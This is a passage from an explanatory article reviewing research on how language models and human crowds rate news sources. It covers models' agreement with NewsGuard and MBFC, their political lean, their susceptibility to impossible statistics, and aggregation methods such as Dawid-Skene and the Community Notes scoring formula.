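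Larger models more often declined to rate little-known sites, while smaller ones made more mistakes in rating them. In *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, Prama and Islam report the same pattern for nine models rating the country's 20 most popular outlets.

Models match the experts much better on some collections of outlets. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, tested Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-oss-120b on 27 American and 20 German outlets. The models' credibility ratings correlated with MBFC's at 0.80 to 0.84 for the American outlets and 0.86 to 0.93 for the German ones. The outlets came from opinion surveys, so most were well known, and their credibility ranged from very good to very bad. Both facts probably make them easier to rank than thousands of miscellaneous websites.

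For *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) downloaded the homepages of 2,286 English-language outlets and asked six models, including DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, to classify each outlet as reliable or unreliable. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it rates unreliable. They were worse at recognising the outlets it rates reliable. GPT-4o mini called 32% of these unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick called 35% unreliable.

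The models also matched MBFC on more than 90% of outlets with high or low credibility, but not on those with medium credibility. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick rated about three quarters of the medium-credibility outlets unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash divided them more evenly. A model rater's label is therefore hardest to predict for medium-credibility outlets, which are also the ones people are most likely to argue about.

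### Political lean

Seven of the nine models that Yang and Menczer tested, all except GPT-4 and o1-mini, favoured left-leaning American sites. The researchers subtracted the expert score for each site from the model's score, and for these seven models the difference was higher for sites that Democrats share than for sites that Republicans share. When the researchers told a model that it was a Republican, it favoured right-leaning sites instead, so an instruction unrelated to any outlet's record can change the ratings.

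Loru and colleagues found a similar lean in their six models. Among outlets that NewsGuard considers reliable, the models rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. The words the models listed as reasons for calling a homepage unreliable often included "trump", "biden" and "deep state", though a careful newspaper also has to use the first two when it covers American politics.

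Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that models may lean left because they agree with experts, whose ratings are closer to Democrats' opinions than to Republicans'. In their American data, MBFC's ratings correlated at 0.72 with Democrats' trust in the outlets and had no significant correlation with Republicans' trust. This could explain why a model agrees more with Democrats. It doesn't explain the other two results, which measure how far models depart from expert ratings, because a model that copied those ratings exactly would have shown no lean on either.

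Models' answers can also agree with certain publishers even when nobody asks about a source. Bashlovkina and colleagues, who call this trusted source alignment, tested Google's 2023 PaLM 2 models with questions based on claims that fact-checkers had already judged. The smallest models scored little better than the 50% expected from guessing, and the best result was about 80%. The test measures what a model learned in training, so a model could do well on it and still rely on a bad page from a search engine.

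### Choosing between sources that conflict

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models of the time real web pages that took opposite sides on contested questions. They report that a page's relevance to the question had the most influence on which side the models believed, and that scientific references and a neutral tone, which people tend to look for, made little difference.

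Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether the name of the source matters. They invented everything so that no model could already know the answer or the source. A model saw two tables about a fictional person, building or event that differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and had to choose between the two versions. The researchers first showed the tables without sources, then attributed each to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user. They measured how much the attribution changed the model's choice:

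source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources)

Here P(A) is the probability that the model gives to version A. Suppose P(A) starts at 50% and rises to 70% when version A comes from a civil registry and version B from a stranger. The model's preference for the registry is then 0.20. The researchers also swapped the order of the tables, because models tend to favour an option based on its position.

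In tests of 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, government agencies ranked first overall as preferred sources and newspapers second, with private people and social media users behind. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 tended to favour newspapers with more readers and social media accounts with more followers, but a person's age, sex or academic title had little effect.

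This ranking resembles that of Ge and colleagues' non-experts, who trusted nearly all government sources and few social media ones. We can't judge from it whether the models chose well, because the facts were invented and have no right answer. Preferring a civil registry for a date of birth is sensible, but preferring a government's account of its own failures would be riskier.

Simply repeating the less credible source's version could also reverse the preference. A web search often returns several copies of the same story, so a model rater could easily encounter this repetition. With extra training, Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

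They also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible and compared the answers with the models' earlier choices. In 139 of the 195 combinations of model and source pair, the model preferred the same source more strongly when asked directly, but in 38 it showed a significant preference for the other source. A company that checked its model rater only by asking which sources it considered credible could misjudge how the model would label claims.

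In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) found a similar gap in a test that does have right answers. They had GPT-4o write documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources from Encyclopaedia Britannica down to the forum 4chan, fan fiction and anonymous conspiracy texts. In one pair, the encyclopedia article gives an agency's budget as $11 billion, while a character in the fan fiction remembers reading that it was $9.5 billion. The researchers gave the models a web address for each document and told them to ignore untrustworthy sources.

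Models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did fairly well when they could choose between a good and a bad source. They did much worse when the only relevant document was a bad one and they should have declined to answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best here, but every model gave the unreliable answer more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly every time. Yet all of them could correctly say which sources were better when asked. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, generally did better than the others, perhaps because they could note that a source was fan fiction before they used it.

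When two sources conflicted, a model that reported both figures got no credit, even though a rater who did the same might be right to label the claim disputed. This rule is reasonable for a budget figure in fan fiction, but in the coffee example it would penalise a model for mentioning both the NHS and James.

Models made more mistakes with real articles than with invented documents. Ahdritz and Kleiman paired 413 Reuters articles with articles on the same events from sites that fact-checkers had marked as unreliable, and inserted a harmless contradiction into each pair, such as the colour of someone's shirt. The models may have done worse because the two articles in each pair were written in much the same style. If so, some of their success with the invented documents came from recognising the style of fan fiction.

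### Checking what a source contains

A page can look well supported when it isn't. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, Chen and colleagues (2024) added made-up references to answers and found that this could shift model raters' preferences towards those answers. A model with a search tool can look up a reference, but a false number in a professional-looking report is harder to catch.

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) used invented workplace conversations to test which sources models believe. In each conversation, a senior colleague, an outside institution, a third-party reference and an analyst disagree about a number, and the model has to give its own estimate. The researchers varied the analyst's message. Sometimes the analyst just states a figure. In other versions, the analyst describes a sensible method, with or without statistics, or uses technical jargon that doesn't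 suit the problem. In the most important version, the method is sensible but one of the statistics is impossible.

They tested six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Qwen 32B, OLMo 3.1 and GPT-5.4. There were three scenarios.

| What the sources disagree about | Impossible statistic | Why it is impossible | How often models identified the flaw when they saw the claim alone |
|---|---|---|---|
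| Customer retention | A 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from a sample of 2,400 | Far too narrow for the sample | 95–100% |
| Return on advertising | A p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment in 14 regions | There are only 3,432 ways to split 14 regions into two equal groups, so the p-value can't be below about 0.0003 | 0–23% |
| Disease prevalence | A correlation of 0.97 between wastewater and clinical data | The measurements are too noisy; the highest published figure is about 0.87 | 75–97% for five models, 20% for GPT-5.4 |

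The retention flaw is the easiest to check. For a rate of 75% in a sample of 2,400, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or about 1.7 percentage points, so the interval should run from roughly 73.3% to 76.7%. The analyst's interval is nearly 60 times narrower and would require a sample of about eight million.

When the models reviewed a claim on its own, they criticised every claim, including the valid ones. Because criticism alone didn't distinguish bad statistics from valid ones, the percentages in the table count only reviews that identified the specific flaw.

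To measure how far a model followed the analyst in the four-way conversation, Pradhan and Goley used a source preference index:

index = (estimate − consensus) / (focal value − consensus)

The focal value is the analyst's figure, and the consensus is the average of the other sources that take a side. The index is 0 if the model's estimate matches the consensus and 1 if it matches the focal value. In one conversation, the other sources put retention at about 82% and the analyst put it at 49%. Sonnet 4.5 identified the analyst's interval as suspiciously narrow but still gave the analysis significant weight, and estimated 52% to 55%. An estimate of 55% gives an index of (55 − 82) / (49 − 82), or about 0.82.

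When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a sensible method was enough to move the models most of the way to the analyst's figure. Unsuitable jargon had hardly any effect, so technical language alone was not enough. Adding valid statistics gave the analyst some extra influence, and impossible statistics gave about 74% as much extra influence. The researchers conclude that models respond to the style of good analysis without checking the numbers in it.

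The disease scenario supports that conclusion better than the advertising scenario does. Five of the six models usually recognised the disease flaw when they saw the claim alone, but were still swayed by the claim in a conversation. The models rarely identified the advertising flaw even when they saw the claim alone, so there was little reason to expect them to discount it in a conversation.

The retention scenario points partly the other way. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, where 25% would mean equal weight. For Opus 4.5, the share was 60% with a sensible method alone, 72% with valid statistics and 60% with impossible ones. The corresponding shares were 44%, 66% and 44% for Sonnet 4.5, and 45%, 62% and 46% for GPT-5.4. This measure is cruder than the index because it combines conversations with different amounts of agreement. By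 this measure, the obviously impossible interval added almost nothing to the analyst's influence on the three models. It didn't reduce that influence either, though an impossible result is arguably a reason to doubt the rest of the analysis.

### Do warnings help?

Pradhan and Goley tried three kinds of warning on the models: a general instruction to think critically about all sources, an instruction to check whether each source's statistics were consistent, and a checklist naming the exact flaws to look for. The general instruction had almost no effect. The table gives the source preference index for valid statistics, then for impossible ones.

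| Model | No warning | Told to check statistics | Given the exact checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.43 | 0.50 / 0.28 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 / 0.64 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.42 / 0.19 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.37 / 0.35 | 0.52 / 0.38 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.48 / 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.71 / 0.65 | 0.55 / 0.46 | 0.81 / 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 / 0.48 | 0.43 / 0.29 | 0.54 / 0.26 |

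The checklist widened the gap between trust in valid statistics and trust in impossible ones for all six models. For GPT-5.4, the gap grew from 0.10 to 0.28, with only a small loss of trust in valid statistics. Opus 4.5 became noticeably more selective even without the checklist. The researchers describe the result as blanket scepticism, because whenever a warning lowered a model's trust in impossible statistics, it also lowered its trust in valid ones. That is true of the cases where trust fell substantially, but it understates the checklist's benefit.

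Still, Pradhan and Goley point out that the checklist is not a practical remedy, because whoever writes it has to know the flaws in advance. The checklist also made Qwen and OLMo follow the analyst more closely, whether or not the statistics were valid. A project that added a warning to its model rater's instructions would need to test the effect on good sources as well as bad ones.

The researchers also tested Qwen and OLMo with probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a piece of information in a model's internal activity. When a model was given a single claim, probes could distinguish valid statistics from impossible ones fairly well, even in a scenario they hadn't been trained on. In the four-way conversation, these probes did little better than chance, while probes for the quality of the method still worked. The models may stop representing the flaw when they have several sources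 to compare, although the probes could have missed a more complicated signal.

### Which sources do models cite?

Citations give some idea of which sources models choose when they can search the whole web. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge about 6,100 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already checked. Two March 2025 versions of GPT-4o with web search cited at least one page for just under two thirds of the claims. They cited fact-checking sites most, followed by news outlets and government sites. Two Gemini 2.0 models with search cited almost nothing.

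The sources that GPT-4o cited mostly had high NewsGuard scores and left-leaning audiences, even after the researchers removed PolitiFact from the data. The researchers can't tell whether this pattern comes from the model, the search engine or the range of good sources on the web.

GPT-4o's choice of sources is also less impressive than it looks. For 44% to 46% of the claims, it cited PolitiFact's own article on that claim, which contains the verdict the researchers used as the reference label. Finding that article is useful, but it is closer to looking up the answer than to weighing evidence. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, including the verdicts, the ordinary GPT-4o scored as high as 0.90 out of 1 on a measure averaged over PolitiFact's six verdicts. Models without search or summaries scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. The models were good at adopting a fact-checker's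 conclusion, but this helps only with claims that a fact-checker has already judged.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared language models with people at writing Community Notes, the short corrections with sources that users can propose for misleading posts on X. A note appears under a post if enough people with differing views find it helpful. From November 2025 to January 2026, the researchers ran a system in which Grok-4-fast searched for evidence and GPT-5-mini wrote the notes. The system published 1,614 notes, and people wrote 1,332 about the same posts.

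The models' notes relied more on established news than the human notes did. Reuters was cited in 7.7% of the models' notes and 1.6% of the human ones. X itself was cited in 4.2% of the models' notes and 18.7% of the human ones. The two groups cited Wikipedia about equally often. On MBFC's scale for factual reporting, which the researchers converted to run from 0 to 5, the models' sources averaged 3.48 and the human writers' sources 3.21. Raters on X also credited the models' notes with good sources more often (58.2% against 51.2%).

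These averages cover only the links that MBFC had rated, which were 57.9% of those in the models' notes and 38.4% of those in human notes. Many of the unrated links led to social media, which may be the best evidence in some cases. If a post misquotes a politician, for example, the politician's original post is better evidence than a news report about it. The search instructions also asked for sources from across the political spectrum, so the results describe one carefully designed system, not what Grok or GPT-5-mini would choose without those instructions. The human notes weren't entirely independent of models, since 2.6% of them cited posts by Grok.

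### Judgement or learned reputation?

A model that gives an outlet the same score as NewsGuard or Media Bias/Fact Check may have assessed the outlet, or it may have learned the outlet's reputation from its training text. The ratings would look identical for well-known outlets, but only a model that can assess sources would be much use on a new website.

The best evidence that models have learned outlets' reputations is that they can still rate outlets fairly accurately from their web addresses alone. When Loru and colleagues replaced the homepages with web addresses, GPT-4o mini's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.79 to 0.77, and Gemini's fell from 0.86 to 0.78. A person who had never heard of an outlet could not assess it from its address. Wenzel Neves and colleagues searched models' explanations for their ratings and found that GPT-oss-120b had named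 MBFC 88 times. They warn that the close match between the models' ratings and MBFC's may be due to MBFC's ratings being in the training data. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that vision-language models, which process images as well as text, have also learned expectations about the credibility of news brands, and that these affect their output.

A member of Loru's research group takes this view furthest, writing in Scientific American, "Where a human judges, a model correlates." That seems too generous to people, since the journalists in Bhuiyan and colleagues' study also mostly cited reputation. Reputation is often good evidence, and a rater who ignored it would have to investigate every outlet from scratch.

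Evidence that models judge sources, rather than just remember their reputations, comes mainly from tests with invented sources. Most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested ranked invented newspapers and agencies in much the same order, so the models had at least learned something general about types of source. Pradhan and Goley's models identified an impossible confidence interval in a message from an invented analyst. Gemini also improved when it saw the homepage, which suggests that it used some of the content, although a homepage usually includes the outlet's name.

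Loru and colleagues tried to compare directly how people and a language model judge sources. They had 50 Italian speakers and programs running on Gemini 2.0 Flash follow the same steps for Italian-language news sites: choose five criteria, look at the homepage and up to two articles, then decide whether the site is reliable. Gemini identified all the sites that NewsGuard rates unreliable, but it also rejected many that NewsGuard rates reliable. The people were about as accurate as random guessing. Gemini gave high priority to whether a site discloses its owners, as NewsGuard does, while the people paid more attention to manipulative language and professional writing.

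This result may reflect what Gemini had already learned about the sites' reputations rather than better judgement. The participants had limited time and could browse only the site itself, so they couldn't look up what others thought of it. NewsGuard also scores sites on whether they disclose their ownership, so a model that had learned NewsGuard's criteria would have an advantage even on a site that wasn't in its training data.

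Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by testing models on outlets that began publishing after the models' training ended, or by showing them the same article under different outlets' names. They could also use outlets whose reliability has changed, such as CNET. With the dates hidden, a model that relies only on CNET's reputation should give articles from before and after its decline about the same rating, while a model that can assess the writing should rate the error-filled ones lower.

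Learned reputation is probably the better explanation for most of the agreement on well-known outlets, since the models do nearly as well without seeing any content. It is a weaker explanation for how models treat unfamiliar sources, where they have to rely on the source's type, style or content. Yang and Menczer point out that someone could create fake review sites to get favourable descriptions of an outlet into the training data. A model that relied on reputation could then trust the outlet even though its articles hadn't changed.

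## Can combining many judgements show which sources are reliable?

A project that doesn't trust any one rater's opinion of a source can ask several raters and combine their answers, which is known as aggregation. The simplest way is a majority vote. If five raters each have a 70% chance of labelling a source correctly, and they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least three of them are right is

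10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five raters are right. The vote is therefore correct about 84% of the time, although no single rater is correct more than 70% of the time.

The gain from combining judgements depends on raters making their errors independently. If all five raters believe the same web page, they will all be right or all be wrong, and the majority will be right 70% of the time, the same as a single rater.

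### Why a real vote gained less

The ordinary raters in the trial by Jain and colleagues were right 75.1% of the time on average. By the same formula, a majority vote of five such raters would be right about 90% of the time if their errors were independent. The actual majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time, so voting added less than six percentage points instead of nearly fifteen.

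Shared errors could explain this. Suppose that on some sentences all the raters find the same page and give the same answer, while on the rest they work independently. To bring the majority down to 80.6%, they would have to share a page and an answer on about 63% of sentences. That seems high but not absurd, since people who type similar questions into a search engine will often see the same first result.

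Uneven difficulty would have much the same effect even without shared pages. If raters were right 90% of the time on three quarters of the sentences and 30% of the time on the rest, they would average 75%. A majority of five would be right about 78% of the time overall, with 99% on the easier sentences but only 16% on the harder ones, where adding more raters would lower accuracy further.

Ties also matter, because the researchers marked a sentence inaccurate when its ratings were evenly split. If six independent raters were each right 75.1% of the time, about 13% of votes would be ties, and the rule would mislabel every accurate sentence with a tied vote. Even if every sentence was accurate and half of them had six ratings, the rule would explain only about three points of the nine-point shortfall. Some reference labels may also be wrong, in which case a correct majority would count as a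 mistake.

These explanations can all be true at once, and the two averages aren't enough to distinguish between them. The individual average reveals little on its own. In a later round of the trial, raters who saw search results and quotations chosen by an AI assistant again averaged 75.1% on 280 difficult sentences, but their majority vote reached 84.5%. To find out why the gains differ, researchers would need to look at how the votes split on each sentence and which pages the raters used.

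### Giving better raters more weight

A majority vote counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. A project could test its raters on questions with known answers and give more weight to the accurate ones, but it may not have any such questions. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate each rater's error rates without known answers. They applied it to patient records, where several observers may record the same thing differently and nobody knows which of them is right.

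Their method alternates between guessing the labels and grading the raters:

1. Guess the label of every item. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) describes majority vote as the common choice.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each rater departs from them.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each label for each item.
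4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 2 uses this formula, where π is the rate at which rater *w* gives label *g* to items whose true label is *j*:

π(w, j, g) = items guessed to be *j* that *w* labelled *g* / all items guessed to be *j* that *w* labelled

Step 3 applies Bayes' rule, as *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) sets out:

P(item is *j*) = p(j) × product of π(w, j, g) over all raters / the same expression summed over every possible label

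Here p(j) is the share of items guessed to be *j*, and *g* is the label each rater gave. After the first round the guesses are probabilities, so a source with a 65% chance of being unreliable adds 0.65 to the next count of unreliable sources.

Suppose three raters judge the same 40 sources. The table groups the sources by the labels they received.

| Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Sources | Majority vote | Chance of being reliable after one round |
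|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Reliable | Reliable | 17 | Reliable | 99% |
| Unreliable | Reliable | Reliable | 1 | Reliable | 35% |
| Reliable | Unreliable | Reliable | 1 | Reliable | 81% |
| Reliable | Reliable | Unreliable | 1 | Reliable | 81% |
| Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable | 7 | Unreliable | Under 1% |
| Reliable | Unreliable | Unreliable | 1 | Unreliable | 9% |
| Unreliable | Reliable | Unreliable | 6 | Unreliable | 1% |
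| Unreliable | Unreliable | Reliable | 6 | Unreliable | 1% |

The majority vote is "reliable" for 20 sources and "unreliable" for 20. Each rater agrees with it on 19 of the 20 "reliable" sources. A also agrees on 19 of the 20 "unreliable" sources, but B and C each agree on only 14. B and C look lenient because each rates 30% of the "unreliable" sources as reliable.

A called one source unreliable that the other two raters called reliable. If it is reliable, the chance of these three labels is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.045. If it is unreliable, the chance is 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.30, or 0.086. Both kinds of source are equally common, so the chance that this one is reliable is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.086), or about 35%. This estimate goes against the majority because two lenient raters missing a bad source is more likely than A making a rare mistake.

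In the second round, this result improves A's record and worsens B's and C's, and the source's chance of being reliable falls to about 17%. Nobody has looked at the source again, so the extra confidence comes entirely from the method's assumptions. A's excellent record is based on only one disagreement with each kind of source.

The method gives more weight to raters whose labels fit the pattern in the group's labels, and it needs many labels from each rater to find that pattern. Jain and colleagues used at most 28 ratings from each person in their first round, too few to estimate a rater's error rates with much precision. The basic version also assumes that a rater is equally likely to err on every item with the same true label, so it ignores differences in difficulty between those items. Gao and Zhou (2013) proved in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced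 Labels* that the approach has sound statistical guarantees under its assumptions, but they too found both pitfalls and advantages compared with majority voting.

### Estimating sources and facts together

A website that states facts is in some ways like a rater who labels them. In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google define a source's accuracy as the probability that a value it gives for a fact is correct. They estimated this for millions of web pages by assuming that accurate sources state true facts and that facts are probably true if accurate sources state them.

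Estimating a source's accuracy requires knowing which claims are true, and estimating which claims are true requires knowing how accurate the sources are, so the calculation needs starting values. In the simplest version, every source begins with the same accuracy, such as 0.8. The program uses these accuracies to calculate the probability that each claim is true, then resets each source's accuracy to the average probability of the claims it makes, and repeats both steps.

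The researchers' example is Barack Obama's nationality. Four pages say USA and two say Kenya. Suppose every page has an accuracy of 0.6 and there are ten possible wrong answers. Each page that gives an answer multiplies that answer's odds by

10 × 0.6 / (1 − 0.6) = 15

USA therefore scores 15⁴, or 50,625, and Kenya scores 15², or 225. The nine answers that no page gives score 1 each. USA's share of the total is 99.5% and Kenya's is 0.4%. If the pages contained no other information, the program would now set the accuracy of the four pages that give USA to 0.995 and that of the two that give Kenya to 0.004.

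The 99.5% confidence from a four-to-two vote depends on the assumption that mistaken pages will be spread across ten wrong answers, so four of them are unlikely to give the same one. If USA and Kenya were the only possible answers, the same six pages would make USA only 69% likely. Agreement is therefore much weaker evidence for a label such as "accurate" or "inaccurate", where there is only one way to be wrong.

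Google's programs also made mistakes in reading the pages. In the example, five programs together extracted "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times, which looks like a tie. The full method estimates each program's error rates as well as each page's accuracy, so it doesn't count a program's misreading as an error on the page.

Dong and colleagues applied this to 2.8 billion extracted facts and scored about 119 million pages. To check the results, they sampled 100 websites with scores above 0.9 and looked at ten facts from each. They judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. The other 15 failed for reasons other than false facts, mostly because their facts were trivial. For example, a site about Hindi films mostly states that the films are in Hindi.

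The scores also gave useful information that popularity did not. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of how much other pages link to a site. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

The method rates sites highly when they state many simple facts that other sites confirm. That is a reasonable test of an online encyclopedia or a directory of birth dates. It is less useful for the coffee example, because "safe in pregnancy" isn't a value that a program can look up on many pages. A parenting site could also be wrong about caffeine even if every birth date it gives is correct.

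### When most raters are wrong, or copy each other

Neither method can establish from the labels alone whether the group is right. If we swap "reliable" and "unreliable" in every conclusion drawn from the table of 40 sources but keep the raters' labels as they are, the 17 sources that everyone called reliable become almost certainly unreliable, and rater A gives the wrong label 95% of the time. These conclusions are absurd, but they fit the labels exactly as well as the original ones, because every row of the table has the same probability under both.

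The method therefore has to assume that most raters are better than chance, and starting from a majority vote builds in that assumption. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) point out in *Spectral Methods meet EM* that the calculation can also reach different answers from different starting points, so they first use a separate statistical method to find a good starting point.

The assumption is usually safe for everyday facts, but it fails for common misconceptions, such as those in TruthfulQA, because most people may be wrong about them. If four out of five raters believed in the invented Swedish disease, the calculation would treat the fifth as careless and give that person less weight on other questions too.

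Dong and colleagues had the same problem with websites. Setting the starting accuracy at 0.8 means assuming that most sources are mostly right. If it were 0.05 instead, with ten possible wrong answers, each extra page that said "USA" would make USA less likely. They got better results by setting the starting accuracies from Freebase, an existing database of facts, which cut the squared error of their main model's probabilities from 0.105 to 0.054. Freebase also supplied many of the reference labels for that test, so part of the improvement may be agreement with Freebase rather than with the truth.

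Copying is harder to deal with. The Dawid-Skene method assumes that once the true label is fixed, one rater's answer gives no information about another's. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes this as the method's key assumption and acknowledges that it simplifies reality. If there were three raters, A, B and C, and C copied B, then B and C would win every vote. The first round would give both a perfect record and count every disagreement as A's error, even if A was right each time.

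Copied websites cause the same problem. Adding three copies of a "Kenya" page to the six pages in the example raises the probability that Obama is Kenyan from 0.4% to 94%. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that some sites copy others. Methods for detecting copies existed in 2015, but making them work on billions of pages was still an open problem.

### Asking people from both parties

One way to reduce shared errors is to choose raters who are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tried this in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019). They asked 1,010 Americans on one platform and 970 on another how familiar they were with 60 mainstream, hyperpartisan and fake-news outlets, and how much they trusted each one. When the researchers gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight, the average trust ratings correlated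 at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

The two parties disagreed mostly about the mainstream outlets. MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?* gives the average trust ratings from one of the surveys, on a scale of 1 to 5. The last column is the unweighted average of the other two.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream outlets | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Fox News | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
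| Hyperpartisan sites | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Fake news sites | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The ratings are good at picking out the worst sites. Across both surveys, every mainstream outlet but one scored above every hyperpartisan or fake news site. The ratings are much less useful for ranking the better outlets. With equal weights, Fox News scores slightly above the mainstream average, although the fact-checkers put it well below the New York Times. The correlation of 0.90 is probably so high in large part because the surveys included many very bad sites, which almost everyone distrusted.

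Unfamiliarity explains part of that distrust. People tend to be sceptical of outlets they don't know, and most people don't know the fake news sites. When Pennycook and Rand excluded ratings from people unfamiliar with an outlet, the crowd became much worse at separating good outlets from bad, because most people who know a fake news site like it. Facebook had planned in 2018 to use only ratings from people who knew the outlet.

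However, a careful new outlet would also score badly because few people had heard of it. Pennycook and Rand suggest showing people some articles before they rate an outlet. Rand also warns that the results may not hold in countries with less press freedom. In a country where most people know only state media, state media could get the best score in the same survey.

A site's audience provides similar information without a survey. In *Political audience diversity and news quality*, Yamaya, Bhadani and colleagues combined the browsing records of 19,298 Americans with NewsGuard's scores. Participants had placed themselves on a scale from 1 (strong Democrat) to 7 (strong Republican), and the researchers measured a site's diversity by the variance of its visitors' positions. Diversity correlated at 0.32 with NewsGuard's score, while audience size correlated at only 0.05.

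A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about 10% of the variation in scores, so audience diversity is weak evidence of reliability at best. The correlation fell to 0.14 when the researchers counted page views instead of visitors, and it was weaker for sites with mostly Democratic audiences. Variance is also an odd measure of diversity. An audience split evenly between strong Democrats and strong Republicans has a variance of 9, while an audience made up entirely of moderates has a variance of 0. A careful site read only by moderates would therefore get the same score for diversity as a propaganda site read only by extremists on one side.

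### How Community Notes looks for unlikely agreement

X's Community Notes system takes the idea further. Its scoring program uses votes to identify raters who usually disagree, without data on their politics, and then finds notes that both groups like.

Raters mark a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula for predicting how rater *u* will rate note *n*:

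predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

The first term, μ, is the same for all ratings, and i(u) is how generous the rater is in general. The numbers f(u) and f(n) place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, and their product is large and positive when the two are on the same side. The remaining term, i(n), is the note's helpfulness after the program has allowed for everyone's viewpoint. X displays the note if i(n) is at least 0.40 and rates it not helpful if i(n) is −0.08 or below. Notes in between stay at "Needs More Ratings".

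Suppose μ is 0.2, no rater is unusually generous, and 100 people rate two notes. The 90 raters with a viewpoint of +1 all call the first note helpful, and the 10 with a viewpoint of −1 all call it unhelpful. The program can fit every vote exactly with f(n) = 0.5 and i(n) = 0.3, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. Although 90% of raters approve of the note, its score of 0.3 is too low for display. The second note has 80% approval in both groups. Since approval doesn't depend on viewpoint, f(n) is 0 and i(n) is 0.6, which is high enough for the note to appear.

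This leaves out a correction for small numbers of ratings. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), the current settings act as if each note started with about nine extra ratings that pull i(n) towards zero. The second note would therefore need about 18 real ratings before its score reached 0.40. The correction makes it harder for a few friends to get a note approved.

Jay Baxter, who speaks for the team behind the algorithm, argues that it uses polarisation. In his view, someone inclined to reject a note will check its sources closely before calling it helpful, so the notes that pass "tend to be really accurate". That is plausible, but the algorithm's only input is votes. It favours notes that people on both sides accept, and they may accept a note because its sources are sound or because they share a mistaken belief. The algorithm also scores notes rather than the websites they cite, so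 a score is only indirect evidence about those websites.

X's official version places viewpoints on a scale with just one dimension. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X chose one dimension to avoid overfitting, which means mistaking random patterns for real ones. Two raters at opposite ends of the scale may still share a nationality or religion, and the program would count their agreement as agreement between opponents even on a question about that country or faith.

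The most common failure is that a note never appears. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* found that this happened to the vast majority of almost two million notes, which can leave divisive misinformation uncorrected. It also found people on Telegram organising to push displayed notes back to "Needs More Ratings". Raters' agreement can also break down without an organised campaign. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that 30.2% of displayed notes later lost their helpful status, as ratings became more polarised once the notes were public.

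### Poor raters and sincere dissenters

A rater who often disagrees with the group may be careless or may know something the others don't. Since September 2022, Community Notes has raised raters' scores when they match a note's eventual status and lowered them when they don't. New members need a minimum score before they can write notes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, argue that this system teaches raters to vote for the status they expect a note to get.

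After the change, the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who stayed moved closer to the centre. Controversial notes also made up a smaller share of the notes that minority raters rated, down 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. The evidence isn't conclusive, because X relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time. But existing members shifted more than people who joined after the change, so new arrivals alone can't explain the shift.

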